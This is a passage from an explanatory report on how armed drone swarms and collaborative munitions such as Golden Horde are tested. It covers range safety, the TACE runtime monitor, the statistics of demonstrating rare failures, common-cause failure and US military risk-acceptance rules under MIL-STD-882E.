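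Going from two vehicles to four raises the number of pairs from one to six. It helps to change only one thing at a time, because a team that adds vehicles and installs new software before the same flight will struggle to tell which change caused a fault. The laboratory's rules allow a team to revise its plan, but the revision may need another review.

A swarm may work well in small groups and then fail when it reaches a certain size. Suppose each drone uses 2.4 per cent of the time available on a shared radio channel. With 32 drones, the channel is busy 77 per cent of the time and the test may go well. With 42, the drones need slightly more than 100 per cent, and messages start to pile up. A team could have predicted this by measuring the channel load at each stage, but not by recording only passes and failures.

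Surrogate vehicles make the early stages affordable, but they change how far a vehicle travels during a message delay. In half a second, a small drone flying at 15 metres a second moves 7.5 metres, while a bomb at 200 metres a second moves 100 metres. Coordination that works on the drone may therefore fail on the bomb, even with the same code and radios. Testers can delay the drone's messages by about 6.7 seconds so that it also moves 100 metres before they arrive, but this disrupts any part of the software that measures time in seconds, such as the rule that treats a munition as destroyed when it stops sending messages.

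### Hazard areas and flight termination

Before a flight, range staff work out where a vehicle could come down if it failed. They clear people from that ground and keep other aircraft out of the airspace above it. Some ranges also set a numerical limit on expected casualties.

For a small drone the calculation is short. Suppose it flies at 20 metres a second at a height of 120 metres, and the emergency system cuts its motors. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for

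√(2 × 120 / 9.8) = 4.9 seconds

and travels about 99 metres forward before it hits the ground. If the safety officer needs two seconds to notice the problem and send the command, the drone covers another 40 metres first. The officer must therefore act at least 139 metres before the edge of the cleared ground, with an extra margin for wind and position errors.

A glide bomb has no motor to shut off in an emergency. If it drops from 9,000 metres and glides eight metres forward for every metre it falls, it can land 72 kilometres away. Clearing that much land in every direction is rarely practical, so the emergency system has to stop the bomb from gliding, for example by locking its fins so that it spirals down.

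Engineers call this flight termination. The termination system works best with its own receiver and power supply, so that a fault in the mission computer can't disable it. One officer can closely watch one vehicle but not fifty, so a large swarm needs more officers or automatic monitoring. If each termination system has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one drone will keep flying when the officer tries to terminate all fifty.

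The officer also has to choose between stopping one stray drone and stopping the whole group. If the officer stops only the stray, its teammates may change course to take over its work, possibly towards the same boundary. Stopping them all prevents that but brings down fifty drones at once. The hazard area should allow for several drones going astray together, because they run the same software and may share a mission file, where one wrong coordinate could send them all over the same boundary.

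Ranges often combine several kinds of protection. DVIDS's *7ATC, DEVCOM Test sUAS-borne Live-Fire Grenade Drops in GTA* (2025), a US military news report, describes a test at the Grafenwöhr training area in Germany in which a single drone dropped a live grenade. The drone had an electronic boundary in its software. Other drones could observe, intercept or disable it, and staff on the ground had devices to disrupt its signal. The team also dropped inert and practice grenades many times before using a live one.

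Some of these layers would work less well on a swarm. Stopping eighteen armed drones might take many more interceptors. Jamming stops a drone that lands or goes home when it loses its link, but military developers want swarms that keep working when jammed. The better a swarm resists jamming, the less its testers can rely on jamming to stop it.

### How TACE takes control

Termination usually destroys the vehicle and ends the test. Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE), a system funded by the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, gives testers a milder option. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico et al., 2018) describes how TACE applies runtime assurance to test ranges.

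Before a flight, the test director sets the limits and chooses a response for each. On the aircraft, a program called the Watchdog reads the aircraft's telemetry and receives information about its surroundings from a ground station. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and commands the autopilot directly, for example to fly to a safe point and circle there. The director can then resume the test, repeat it under different conditions or move on to another. A person can also fly the aircraft over its ordinary control link.

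Testers at Edwards used TACE on the Lynx, a hand-launched aircraft that cost a small fraction of the price of the similar RQ-20 Puma. They put the Watchdog and the autonomy software on separate small computers so that a crash in one would not affect the other. Ten progressively harder scenarios covered four kinds of violation:

- flying too close to another aircraft
- losing the radio link
- exceeding one of the aircraft's own limits, such as its maximum bank angle
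- crossing a boundary, either out of the test area or into a forbidden zone inside it

In one scenario, two real Lynx aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one detected the vehicle, it sent the position to the other, which flew over to join it. This brought the two too close together. The Watchdog responded, and both aircraft abandoned the target and flew to different circling points.

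Lutz and colleagues report that the system worked in these trials, but some of them had developed it and others were adopting it. Ten scenarios with small aircraft show that it can respond to each kind of violation, but are too few to show how often it would miss one. The Watchdog depends on the aircraft's telemetry, so a false GPS position could mislead it as well as the aircraft. A larger swarm would also complicate the response, because fifty aircraft would need fifty circling points and non-crossing routes to them.

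The US Navy's Atlantic Test Range wanted a simpler system to keep unmanned aircraft inside a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace. It used only the boundary function and ran it as an operator aid on the ground, to avoid installing another computer on the aircraft. This setup is easier to adopt, but it protects the boundary only if the radio link works and the operator acts in time.

### How containment changes the test

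The second Lynx flew to the target its partner had found, as a cooperative search requires. The testers had arranged for this to trigger the Watchdog, so the result was a success for TACE. If they had wanted to learn how well the two aircraft could track a target together, the takeover would have ended the run just as it became useful.

Every common precaution removes something from the test:

| Precaution | What testers can no longer observe |
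|---|---|
| Minimum distance between aircraft | Tight formations and attacks that converge on one point |
| Boundary around the test area | Pursuit of a target that leaves the area |
| Return home after losing the link | Behaviour during long periods of jamming |
| Simulated jamming | The response of real receivers to a hostile signal |
| Simulated teammates | Interference from a large number of real radios |

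Testers can work around some of these limits. They can keep the vehicles at different heights, or give each one a slightly different target position so they rehearse a converging attack without meeting. The Edwards team planned to use software to imitate lost communications and GPS jamming, which leaves the real safety link working. With these methods, the swarm software still has to make the same decisions, but some of the physical effects are missing, so a separate test has to cover them.

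Interventions also complicate the results. Suppose a swarm flies 100 missions, the Watchdog stops 12 and the other 88 succeed. Leaving out the 12 gives a success rate of 100 per cent, and counting them all as failures gives 88 per cent. The swarm might have recovered in some of the 12 and crashed in others. Leaving them out is the worse choice, since these are the runs in which the swarm got into trouble. The test plan should set the counting rule before the first flight, because afterwards the developers will prefer the rule that gives the higher success rate.

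Some trial organisers think ranges are too cautious. Nathan Ecelbarger, president of the US National Drone Association, complained in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) that restrictions and red tape prevent armed swarm tests at many military sites. His complaint is fair if a rule written for one large aircraft makes it impossible to fly ten small ones. But an unfamiliar swarm is more likely than an established weapon to do something its testers did not plan for. Expanding the tests gradually meets part of his complaint, because a team can relax a limit once earlier flights have shown that the swarm stays well inside it.

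### The three Golden Horde flights

Golden Horde, the Air Force programme that gave guided bombs a shared playbook, flew three times in a little over five months, with more bombs and harder objectives each time.

| Date | Bombs | What the flight added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Sharing data and updating targets in flight | Partial success |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | A larger radio network and a synchronised attack on two targets | The bombs made the synchronised attack |
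| 25 May 2021 | 6 | A ground station, a target update from outside the group and a synchronised attack on one target | The flight met all three objectives |

Scott reported in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* that a software load error in the first flight kept the bombs from passing targeting updates to each other. The Air Force Research Laboratory said instead that the bombs did agree on their targets, but the new commands could not reach the navigation system inside each bomb. The laboratory's account is probably right, because it is more detailed and the laboratory was closer to the data.

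If so, checking the software version before take-off might have caught the fault at less expense. Still, the flight showed that the collaborative software could perform its function in the air, which left the engineers with a much smaller problem to fix.

Eglin Air Force Base reported that the laboratory updated the software during the test series, which allowed a more rigorous evaluation of the bombs' autonomy. The second flight used twice as many bombs as the first and added a synchronised attack, in which two bombs hit separate targets at the same time.

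For the last flight, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, two F-16s released six bombs at the same time, four from one aircraft and two from the other. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) lists three objectives. The first was to connect all six bombs and a ground station by radio, raising the number of possible links to 21, from six in the second flight. The second was to send the bombs a new high-priority target from the ground. The third was for two bombs to hit a single location at the same time, while two others repeated the synchronised attack on separate targets. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's timing software handled the new kind of attack without changes.

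The update from the ground shows that people could redirect the bombs after launch by sending them a message. This makes message authentication more important, since an enemy who could forge such an update could redirect the bombs too.

Golden Horde's last flight had clear objectives, so it was closer to a formal test than many later swarm events. The flight passed, but outsiders cannot judge how hard that was because the laboratory's announcement does not include the maximum time allowed between synchronised impacts or how far from the target a bomb could land. None of the three objectives required the group to recover from losing a bomb or a radio link, although re-forming after losses was one of the main reasons for building such weapons.

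The three flights used 12 bombs, but they do not amount to 12 trials of one design, because the software changed along the way and bombs released together share the same weather, messages and mission plan. The final arrangement of six bombs flew once. The flights are good evidence that the idea can work but very weak evidence about how often it would fail.

The programme ended for reasons other than its test results. The Air Force had planned a second collaborative weapon, based on Raytheon's Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, and a complex scenario in 2022 in which the decoys would fly with the bombs. It dropped both plans, according to Defense News. General Arnold Bunch said in June 2021 that Golden Horde would not, for the time being, become a program of record (a planned and funded acquisition programme). The flights had shown that bombs could coordinate, but not whether the advantage was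 worth the price, and the Air Force left that question to virtual experiments in Colosseum. Because the Air Force cancelled the 2022 scenario, Golden Horde never tested two different kinds of weapon together, which would have been a harder test of the shared software.

### Demonstrations and tests in 2026

A demonstration shows that something can happen at least once. A test measures performance against a criterion set beforehand, so it can produce a clear failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's rules count demonstrations as tests, so they also go through technical and safety reviews. Careful review makes a demonstration safer, but the public can't judge the result unless the organisers publish what would have counted as failure.

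At Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January 2026, troops launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. Some carried explosives, and a lead drone guided the other three to their targets. A defence official told DefenseScoop that this was the first "kinetic drone swarm" on American soil, meaning one that attacked with live explosives. When asked, the official did not specify whether the drones had used artificial intelligence.

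Auterion, which supplied technology for the event, said in a statement carried by Defense and Munitions that one operator had commanded three autonomous drones to destroy three separate targets. It said this proved that one person can now deliver combat power that used to require entire formations. The company may have counted three drones instead of four because it left out the leader. The claim about combat power goes far beyond the evidence, because the targets were inflatable tanks that could not jam radios or shoot at the drones. A test would also have removed the leader in some runs to find out what the other three drones did without it.

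The British Army's trials lasted longer. According to Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, soldiers completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight unmanned aircraft, and the Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027. BlueBear, which Saab owns, and a consortium led by Applied Intuition supplied competing options. The Army tried both in realistic conditions to judge how well they could carry out representative battlefield tasks.

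Eight weeks of trials with soldiers at the controls should provide much better evidence about operators, weather and maintenance than a single show. Testing two competing options also allows a fair comparison if both faced the same tasks under similar conditions. But Dstl helped to create the swarm, and its announcement calls the work a success without giving pass criteria, failure counts or the result of the comparison, though the Army may have all of these. The public evidence shows that soldiers could operate an eight-aircraft swarm for weeks, but not how reliably it did its job.

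The US Army used more drones at its Grafenwöhr event on 12 November 2026. A ground robot called R3NEGADE drove out of a six-metre shipping container and launched 18 drones, according to Chip.pl's *Mieści się w kontenerze i wypuszcza rój dronów* (2026). A separate cargo drone had dropped a smoke charge on the target, and the 18 then made what the Army described as a coordinated autonomous attack. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, calls the event a live-fire demonstration and says the Army is evaluating options for future formations.

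The Army has not disclosed how it divided the work between the operator and the software, according to 24tv.ua's *Американский наземный робот запустил рой из 18 дронов-камикадзе*. Chip.pl adds that the Army has not said whether the drones cooperated in flight or each followed a prepared task, and has given no details about jamming or moving targets. Eighteen drones with separate flight plans and well-chosen launch times could look just like a swarm on video.

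A fairly simple test could distinguish the two. Testers could assign the 18 drones to six aim points, three to each, with instructions to keep at least two drones on every point. After launch, they would remove all three drones assigned to one point, without signaling the loss to the others in advance. Drones with fixed tasks would leave that point uncovered. In a working swarm, two of the remaining 15 would move over from other points. To pass, the swarm might have to get at least two drones to every aim point within 60 seconds of the loss in nine out of ten runs. Ten runs with live warheads would use as many as 180 drones, so the testers would have good reason to fly most runs with recoverable surrogates.

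## How much testing supports a claim about rare failures

A swarm that covers for its missing drones in nine of ten test runs can clearly reassign work, but it may still fail often. A swarm that fails in 39 per cent of missions would succeed in at least nine of ten runs about one time in twenty. Showing that failures are rare takes many more runs, and a short calculation gives the number.

### Missions without a failure

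Let p be the probability that a swarm fails in a mission. If missions are independent, the swarm gets through n of them without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than p, testers need enough missions that a swarm with failure probability p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

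n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free missions needed | Time at one mission a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 month |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 8,200 years |

If p is small, it takes roughly 3/p missions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a swarm's failure rate is below p. For a claimed rate below 1 in 100, that means 299 missions. If one mission fails, the test needs 473 missions in total. Good swarms can also fail the test. A swarm that fails on average once in 1,000 missions, ten times better than the claim, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299.

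*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent means, if the failure rate were above the limit, testers would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. It doesn't mean that the swarm has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. That chance depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

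The formula also requires independent missions flown under the conditions of use. If a team flies 299 missions in one calm week at one range, the weather and radio conditions are nearly the same each time, so the flights provide much less information than 299 independent missions would. Failures can also occur consecutively. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyzes self-driving cars and finds that failures increase the amount of testing needed, and that consecutive failures increase it further.

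### What three flights can establish

Three successful flights give an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63,

so a team could claim only that its swarm fails less than about 63 per cent of the time. With one failure in three flights, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.05,

which is about 86 per cent.

Golden Horde's first flight missed its intended targets, so the 86 per cent figure seems fairer. But neither figure strictly applies, because the Air Force changed the software and the number of bombs between flights. The final software flew once, with six bombs, and one success gives a limit of 95 per cent. Counting bombs instead of flights gives two failures in 12 and a limit of 44 per cent, but both failures came from the same wrong software load, so they were one event.

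### The limits of testing alone

Engineers first faced the most extreme form of this problem in civil aviation, where a common requirement for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

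In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

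Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result from the other direction. Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer has no other information about it. They calculate the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99 per cent chance of running another ten without failure, but only a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000. A 50 per cent chance of another billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

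Armed swarms don't have to meet the aviation figure. Many fly for only minutes, and Littlewood and Strigini note that militaries often accept less safety than civil operators because sophisticated technology also protects them from the enemy. But supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 flights still requires almost a thousand times as many flights as Golden Horde made.

How far testing can go depends on the system. Butler and Finelli found that about 16 days of testing could show that software which receives one input a month meets the aviation figure, if each test took a tenth of a second. Swarm software processes new inputs many times a second, so running its tests faster than real use would save little time. Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.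 They had argued only that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and the money available.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's Dstl, argues more hopefully that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all of them. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and a team that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. That is a good reason to ask for a number where testers can get one, such as how often a swarm loses track of a task in ordinary radio conditions.

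### Adding simulated missions

A simulator can run three million missions, so it is tempting to let it supply the missing trials. Let pₛ be the probability of a failure in simulation and pᵣ the probability in reality. If the two differ by no more than d, then

pᵣ ≤ pₛ + d.

Three million simulated missions without a failure would put pₛ below one in a million. But if the reality gap could make d as large as 0.02, the real swarm might still fail in 2 per cent of missions.

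Only live data can put an upper bound on d. If the swarm flies 299 real missions without failing, pᵣ is below 0.01, so the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by at most 0.01. Showing that d is below 0.001 in the same way takes 2,995 live missions, the number testers had hoped to avoid.

Testers can do better if they measure the causes of failure instead of counting failed missions. One flight produces thousands of message delays, so a few dozen flights might establish quite precisely how often a message arrives more than a second late. If late messages cause the failure, testers can then use the simulator to estimate how often it happens. But this covers only the causes included in the simulator, and the bombs' wrong software load would probably not have been one of them.

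Engineers can also use importance sampling, which simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and then weights the results by their real frequency. Suppose heavy jamming occurs in one mission out of 1,000, and the swarm fails in 20 per cent of jammed missions. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to produce 1,000 jammed missions. Engineers can instead simulate 1,000 jammed missions and multiply the measured failure rate by 1/1,000 to find that jamming adds 0.0002 to the failure probability. This works well for weather, because engineers can look up its frequency. But an enemy who discovers the swarm's weakness may jam every mission, which would raise the failure probability from jamming to 0.2.

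In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so it matters more whether engineers can trust the software that runs the tests and the "oracle". The oracle is the check that decides whether each run passed. If it misses half of all failures, 2,995 clean runs support a claim of about 1 failure in 500 runs instead of 1 in 1,000.

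### Using what engineers already know

The calculations so far use only the results of testing the whole swarm. In practice, engineers have also read the code, proved some properties and tested the parts. With Bayesian statistics, they can use this knowledge to set a prior, which is the probability that the swarm is good enough before they test it as a whole. They then update the prior with the test results.

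A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one. Zhao and colleagues ask for less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the claim p. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After n clean missions, the probability that the claim is true is at least

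θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The top line is the case in which the swarm only just meets the goal. The last term is the case in which it misses the claim by a hair, which is the hardest kind of bad swarm to detect. For a claim of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these numbers:

| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Clean missions needed to reach 95 per cent |
|---|---|
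| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident in the claim needs fewer than a third of the 2,995 missions in the classical calculation, while one who starts at 50 per cent needs slightly more than 2,995. An assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no tests, because that prior already meets the required confidence.

The argument therefore depends on where θ comes from. A company might cite its record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90 per cent chance therefore requires eight successes in eight projects. Each of those projects would have to resemble the new swarm, and somebody would have to know that each product actually achieved its target. Probably no maker of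 armed swarms has such a record.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods as a better foundation. A swarm's boundary monitor might justify strong prior confidence that no vehicle will leave the area, but it would not support the claim that the swarm covers every target. Bayesian methods can therefore greatly reduce test flying for some claims and save very little for others. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, which is a reason to discount confident priors generally.

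Poor records can also undermine the calculation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by braking unnecessarily and two by missing a danger. A log that records only "four failures" omits this difference. The paper shows that assessors who try to use such data cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A swarm's log should therefore record unnecessary aborts separately from dives on the wrong aim point.

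### What an update does to earlier evidence

Suppose a swarm completes 2,995 missions without a failure, and its developers then change one trigger in the playbook. Strictly, the claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applies only to the old software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version the claim is about.

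Even a small change to the software can do great harm, which is a reason to discard all earlier test results after one. Littlewood and Strigini write that the loss of reliability from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. In the fuzz tests described earlier, two repairs that each worked alone left the swarm stuck when combined.

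The usual compromise is regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests to check that the software still does what it did before. Whether these tests reveal a new fault depends on how often it causes a failure. Running 29 test missions gives about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that causes a failure in one mission out of ten, but only about a 3 per cent chance of revealing one that causes a failure in one mission out of 1,000. A short retest can therefore support a modest claim about reliability, but not the stronger claim that the original testing supported.

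Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the assessor treats the failure rates before and after the change as two related unknowns. Later research, which Salako and Muhammad summarise, shows how safe operation before a change can support claims about the new version if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption might be reasonable for a corrected map coordinate, but it is much harder to defend for a retrained neural network, because nobody can list what changed.

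### Reliability growth curves

Developers fix faults as they find them, so a failure rate averaged over the whole programme may overstate how often the latest version fails. Testers try to account for this with a reliability growth curve. They plot failures against testing time, fit a curve to the improvement, and use it to estimate the current failure rate or predict when the rate will reach a target.

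The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such curves for autonomous systems. It suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, and using the trend to estimate when a system will be good enough and whether it is falling behind. It also lists mistakes such as choosing an unsuitable model, estimating its parameters badly and ignoring its assumptions. Most models don't account for changes in the environment, and simple ones may not suit complex systems.

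Two assumptions behind growth curves matter especially for swarms. Test missions must resemble real ones, and most models assume that every repair works, or at least average out the bad ones. If a swarm fails 12 times in its first 100 missions, six times in the next 100 and three times in the 100 after that, a growth curve predicts one or two failures in the next 100. That prediction no longer applies if the testers then add jamming or double the number of drones. Golden Horde's flights would have made a poor growth curve for this reason.

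Reliability also improves more slowly as testing continues, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

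Butler and Finelli tested whether a reliability growth curve could show that software meets the aviation requirement. They used an experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending the curve, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

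For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues accept growth curves as a planning tool but reject safety decisions based directly on extrapolating them. The same distinction makes sense for swarms. A programme manager can use a curve to decide where to put more engineers, but an official who has to accept the risk needs results from the version that the military will use.

### When vehicles fail together

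Swarms have spare vehicles, which seems to make individual failures less important. Suppose a target needs one hit and each munition independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance that every munition fails is 1 in 1,000 with three munitions and 1 in 1,000,000 with six.

Suppose they also share a software fault that disables every munition in one mission out of 200. The probability that all six fail rises to just over 1 in 200, and sending sixty would not bring it below 1 in 200. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Spare vehicles protect well against worn motors and flat batteries, but much less against errors in code that all the vehicles run.

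Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Having eight aircraft did not protect against the failure, because they all ran the same software and crossed the same line.

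Using different software in different vehicles helps somewhat. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. They conclude that diverse versions improve reliability, but much less than they would if the versions failed independently.

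Testing can't easily show that two versions fail independently either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would predict a joint failure about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate were once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times higher, a test lasting 100 years would most likely still show no joint failures. Vehicles in a swarm must also follow the same rules for exchanging messages, even if their software differs. If those rules treat a silent munition as a destroyed one, every version will make that mistake.

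### Harm before anyone can intervene

Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the harm a weapon can do before a human corrects it matters as well as how often it fails. He calls this harm the weapon's damage potential, which depends on the warhead, the surroundings, the time between the fault and the correction, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach.

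He compares weapons that attack radars and supposes they all use the same flawed targeting software. The HARM, an American missile fired at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a munition that circles while it searches, can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to make a mistake, but it can hit only one target. A reusable drone that chose its own targets could keep making mistakes until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, that person could stop the drone after the first bad one.

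A weapon that fails less often can still be more dangerous if each failure does more harm. Suppose one design fails in 1 mission out of 100, and its operator always stops it after one wrong attack, for an average of 0.01 wrong attacks per mission. Another design fails in 1 mission out of 1,000 but makes 20 wrong attacks before anyone can intervene, for an average of 0.02. The second design fails a tenth as often but causes twice as many wrong attacks on average, all of them in rare failures that a short test would probably miss.

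Rare failures are more dangerous when weapons run identical software. Scharre asks militaries to add up the potential damage from every weapon of a type in use at one time, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

Scharre's argument depends on the human being able to help. He acknowledges that an operator may notice a fault only after the first wrong attack, and that some systems act too fast for a supervisor to react. Approval can also become a formality if the operator lacks the information to judge each target. His paper reasons from cases and gives no failure rates, so it can't show how often human approval would prevent harm in a real swarm.

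It does draw attention to quantities that testers can measure with far fewer flights. They can count a swarm's warheads before launch, and they can inject a fault during exercises and time how long operators take to notice it and stop the attack. If a swarm sends one munition every two seconds and operators usually need ten seconds to stop it, about five munitions will already be on their way. Thirty exercises would give a useful estimate of that delay, whereas thirty clean missions would barely support a claim that the swarm fails less than one time in ten.

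## How US military rules assess and accept residual software risk

Even with an accurate failure rate for a swarm, someone must weigh that rate against the harm each failure could do and decide whether to formally accept the remaining risk. In the US military, two documents govern most of this step. Military Standard 882E, the system-safety standard, grades hazards, and the grade determines how senior the person accepting the risk must be. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, determines what testing the weapon goes through first. Both leave officials to judge how much risk is acceptable.

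The Department of Defense issued 882E, *System Safety* (2012), in May 2012 and amended it with Change 1 in September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version as the most current. In slides from 2024, DeLuca reports that reviewers had found 62 gaps in 882E and that the Air Force would draft a successor, 882F, if a joint working group recommended it. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a May 2026 supplement to its safety rules, still cites 882E. The tables below come from the 2012 text.

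### The matrix of severity and probability

Engineers first grade a hazard by the harm it could cause. The standard has four severity categories, which also cover environmental damage:

| Severity | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
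| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

They then estimate how likely the harm is over the life of the item and read the risk level from a matrix. The standard describes the probability levels in words, and an appendix gives example numbers, shown here in brackets:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
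|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a worn motor has a 1 in 2,000 chance, over a drone's service life, of dropping the drone on someone and killing them. That is a Remote chance of a Catastrophic mishap, so the risk is Serious. But suppose the engineers treat a swarm of fifty drones as the item. The chance that at least one of them kills someone this way is

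1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰ = 2.5 per cent,

which is Probable, and the risk becomes High. The drones are the same in both calculations. The standard describes each probability level both for a single item and for a fleet, so an official who reads "Serious" on a form needs to know whether it refers to one drone or all fifty.

Under the example numbers, flight testing can also contribute little at the lower probability levels. A bomb flies once, so its life is one mission. By the earlier calculation, a rating of Occasional would need 299 missions without a failure, Remote 2,995 and Improbable about three million. Golden Horde's final software flew once, so on flight evidence alone its failures would be rated Frequent.

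Under the standard, representative numerical data are preferable where they exist, but engineers without them can choose a probability level by its description. "Remote", for instance, means unlikely but possible during the item's life. Two careful engineers could easily disagree about whether a hazard in a new swarm fits that description.

### Who signs

A system with a High risk rating can still go ahead, but a more senior official must accept the risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition instructions, the component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official in a military service, accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts Serious risks, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. A representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. These steps must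 happen before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition is circular, because a risk becomes acceptable when that authority accepts it. If the Army and the Navy bought the same swarm with the same Serious risk, the Army's official could accept the risk and the Navy's could refuse, and both would have followed the standard.

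Letting a senior official decide, rather than setting a fixed limit, allows the accepted risk to depend on the circumstances. A commander facing an attack may reasonably accept a risk that would be unacceptable in a training exercise, and a fixed limit might forbid the safer of two bad options. Making the official answer for the decision also gives them a reason to ask hard questions. But these benefits depend on the official understanding the risk, and a one-word rating contains little information about how a swarm might fail.

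The standard defines "event risk" as the risk of a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or fielding. Accepting the risk of using twelve drones with version 4 of their software in a demonstration therefore doesn't cover using them with version 5 in a war.

### Why software gets a different grade

The matrix needs a probability, and the standard's treatment of software starts from the difficulty of finding one. A motor has a record of wear from thousands of similar motors. New swarm code has no such record, and its faults depend on its design and inputs instead of age. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hazardous hardware. It has five categories:

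- Autonomous software controls the hardware and leaves no possibility of a planned, safe intervention before harm results.
- Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that another controller must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each defined hazard.
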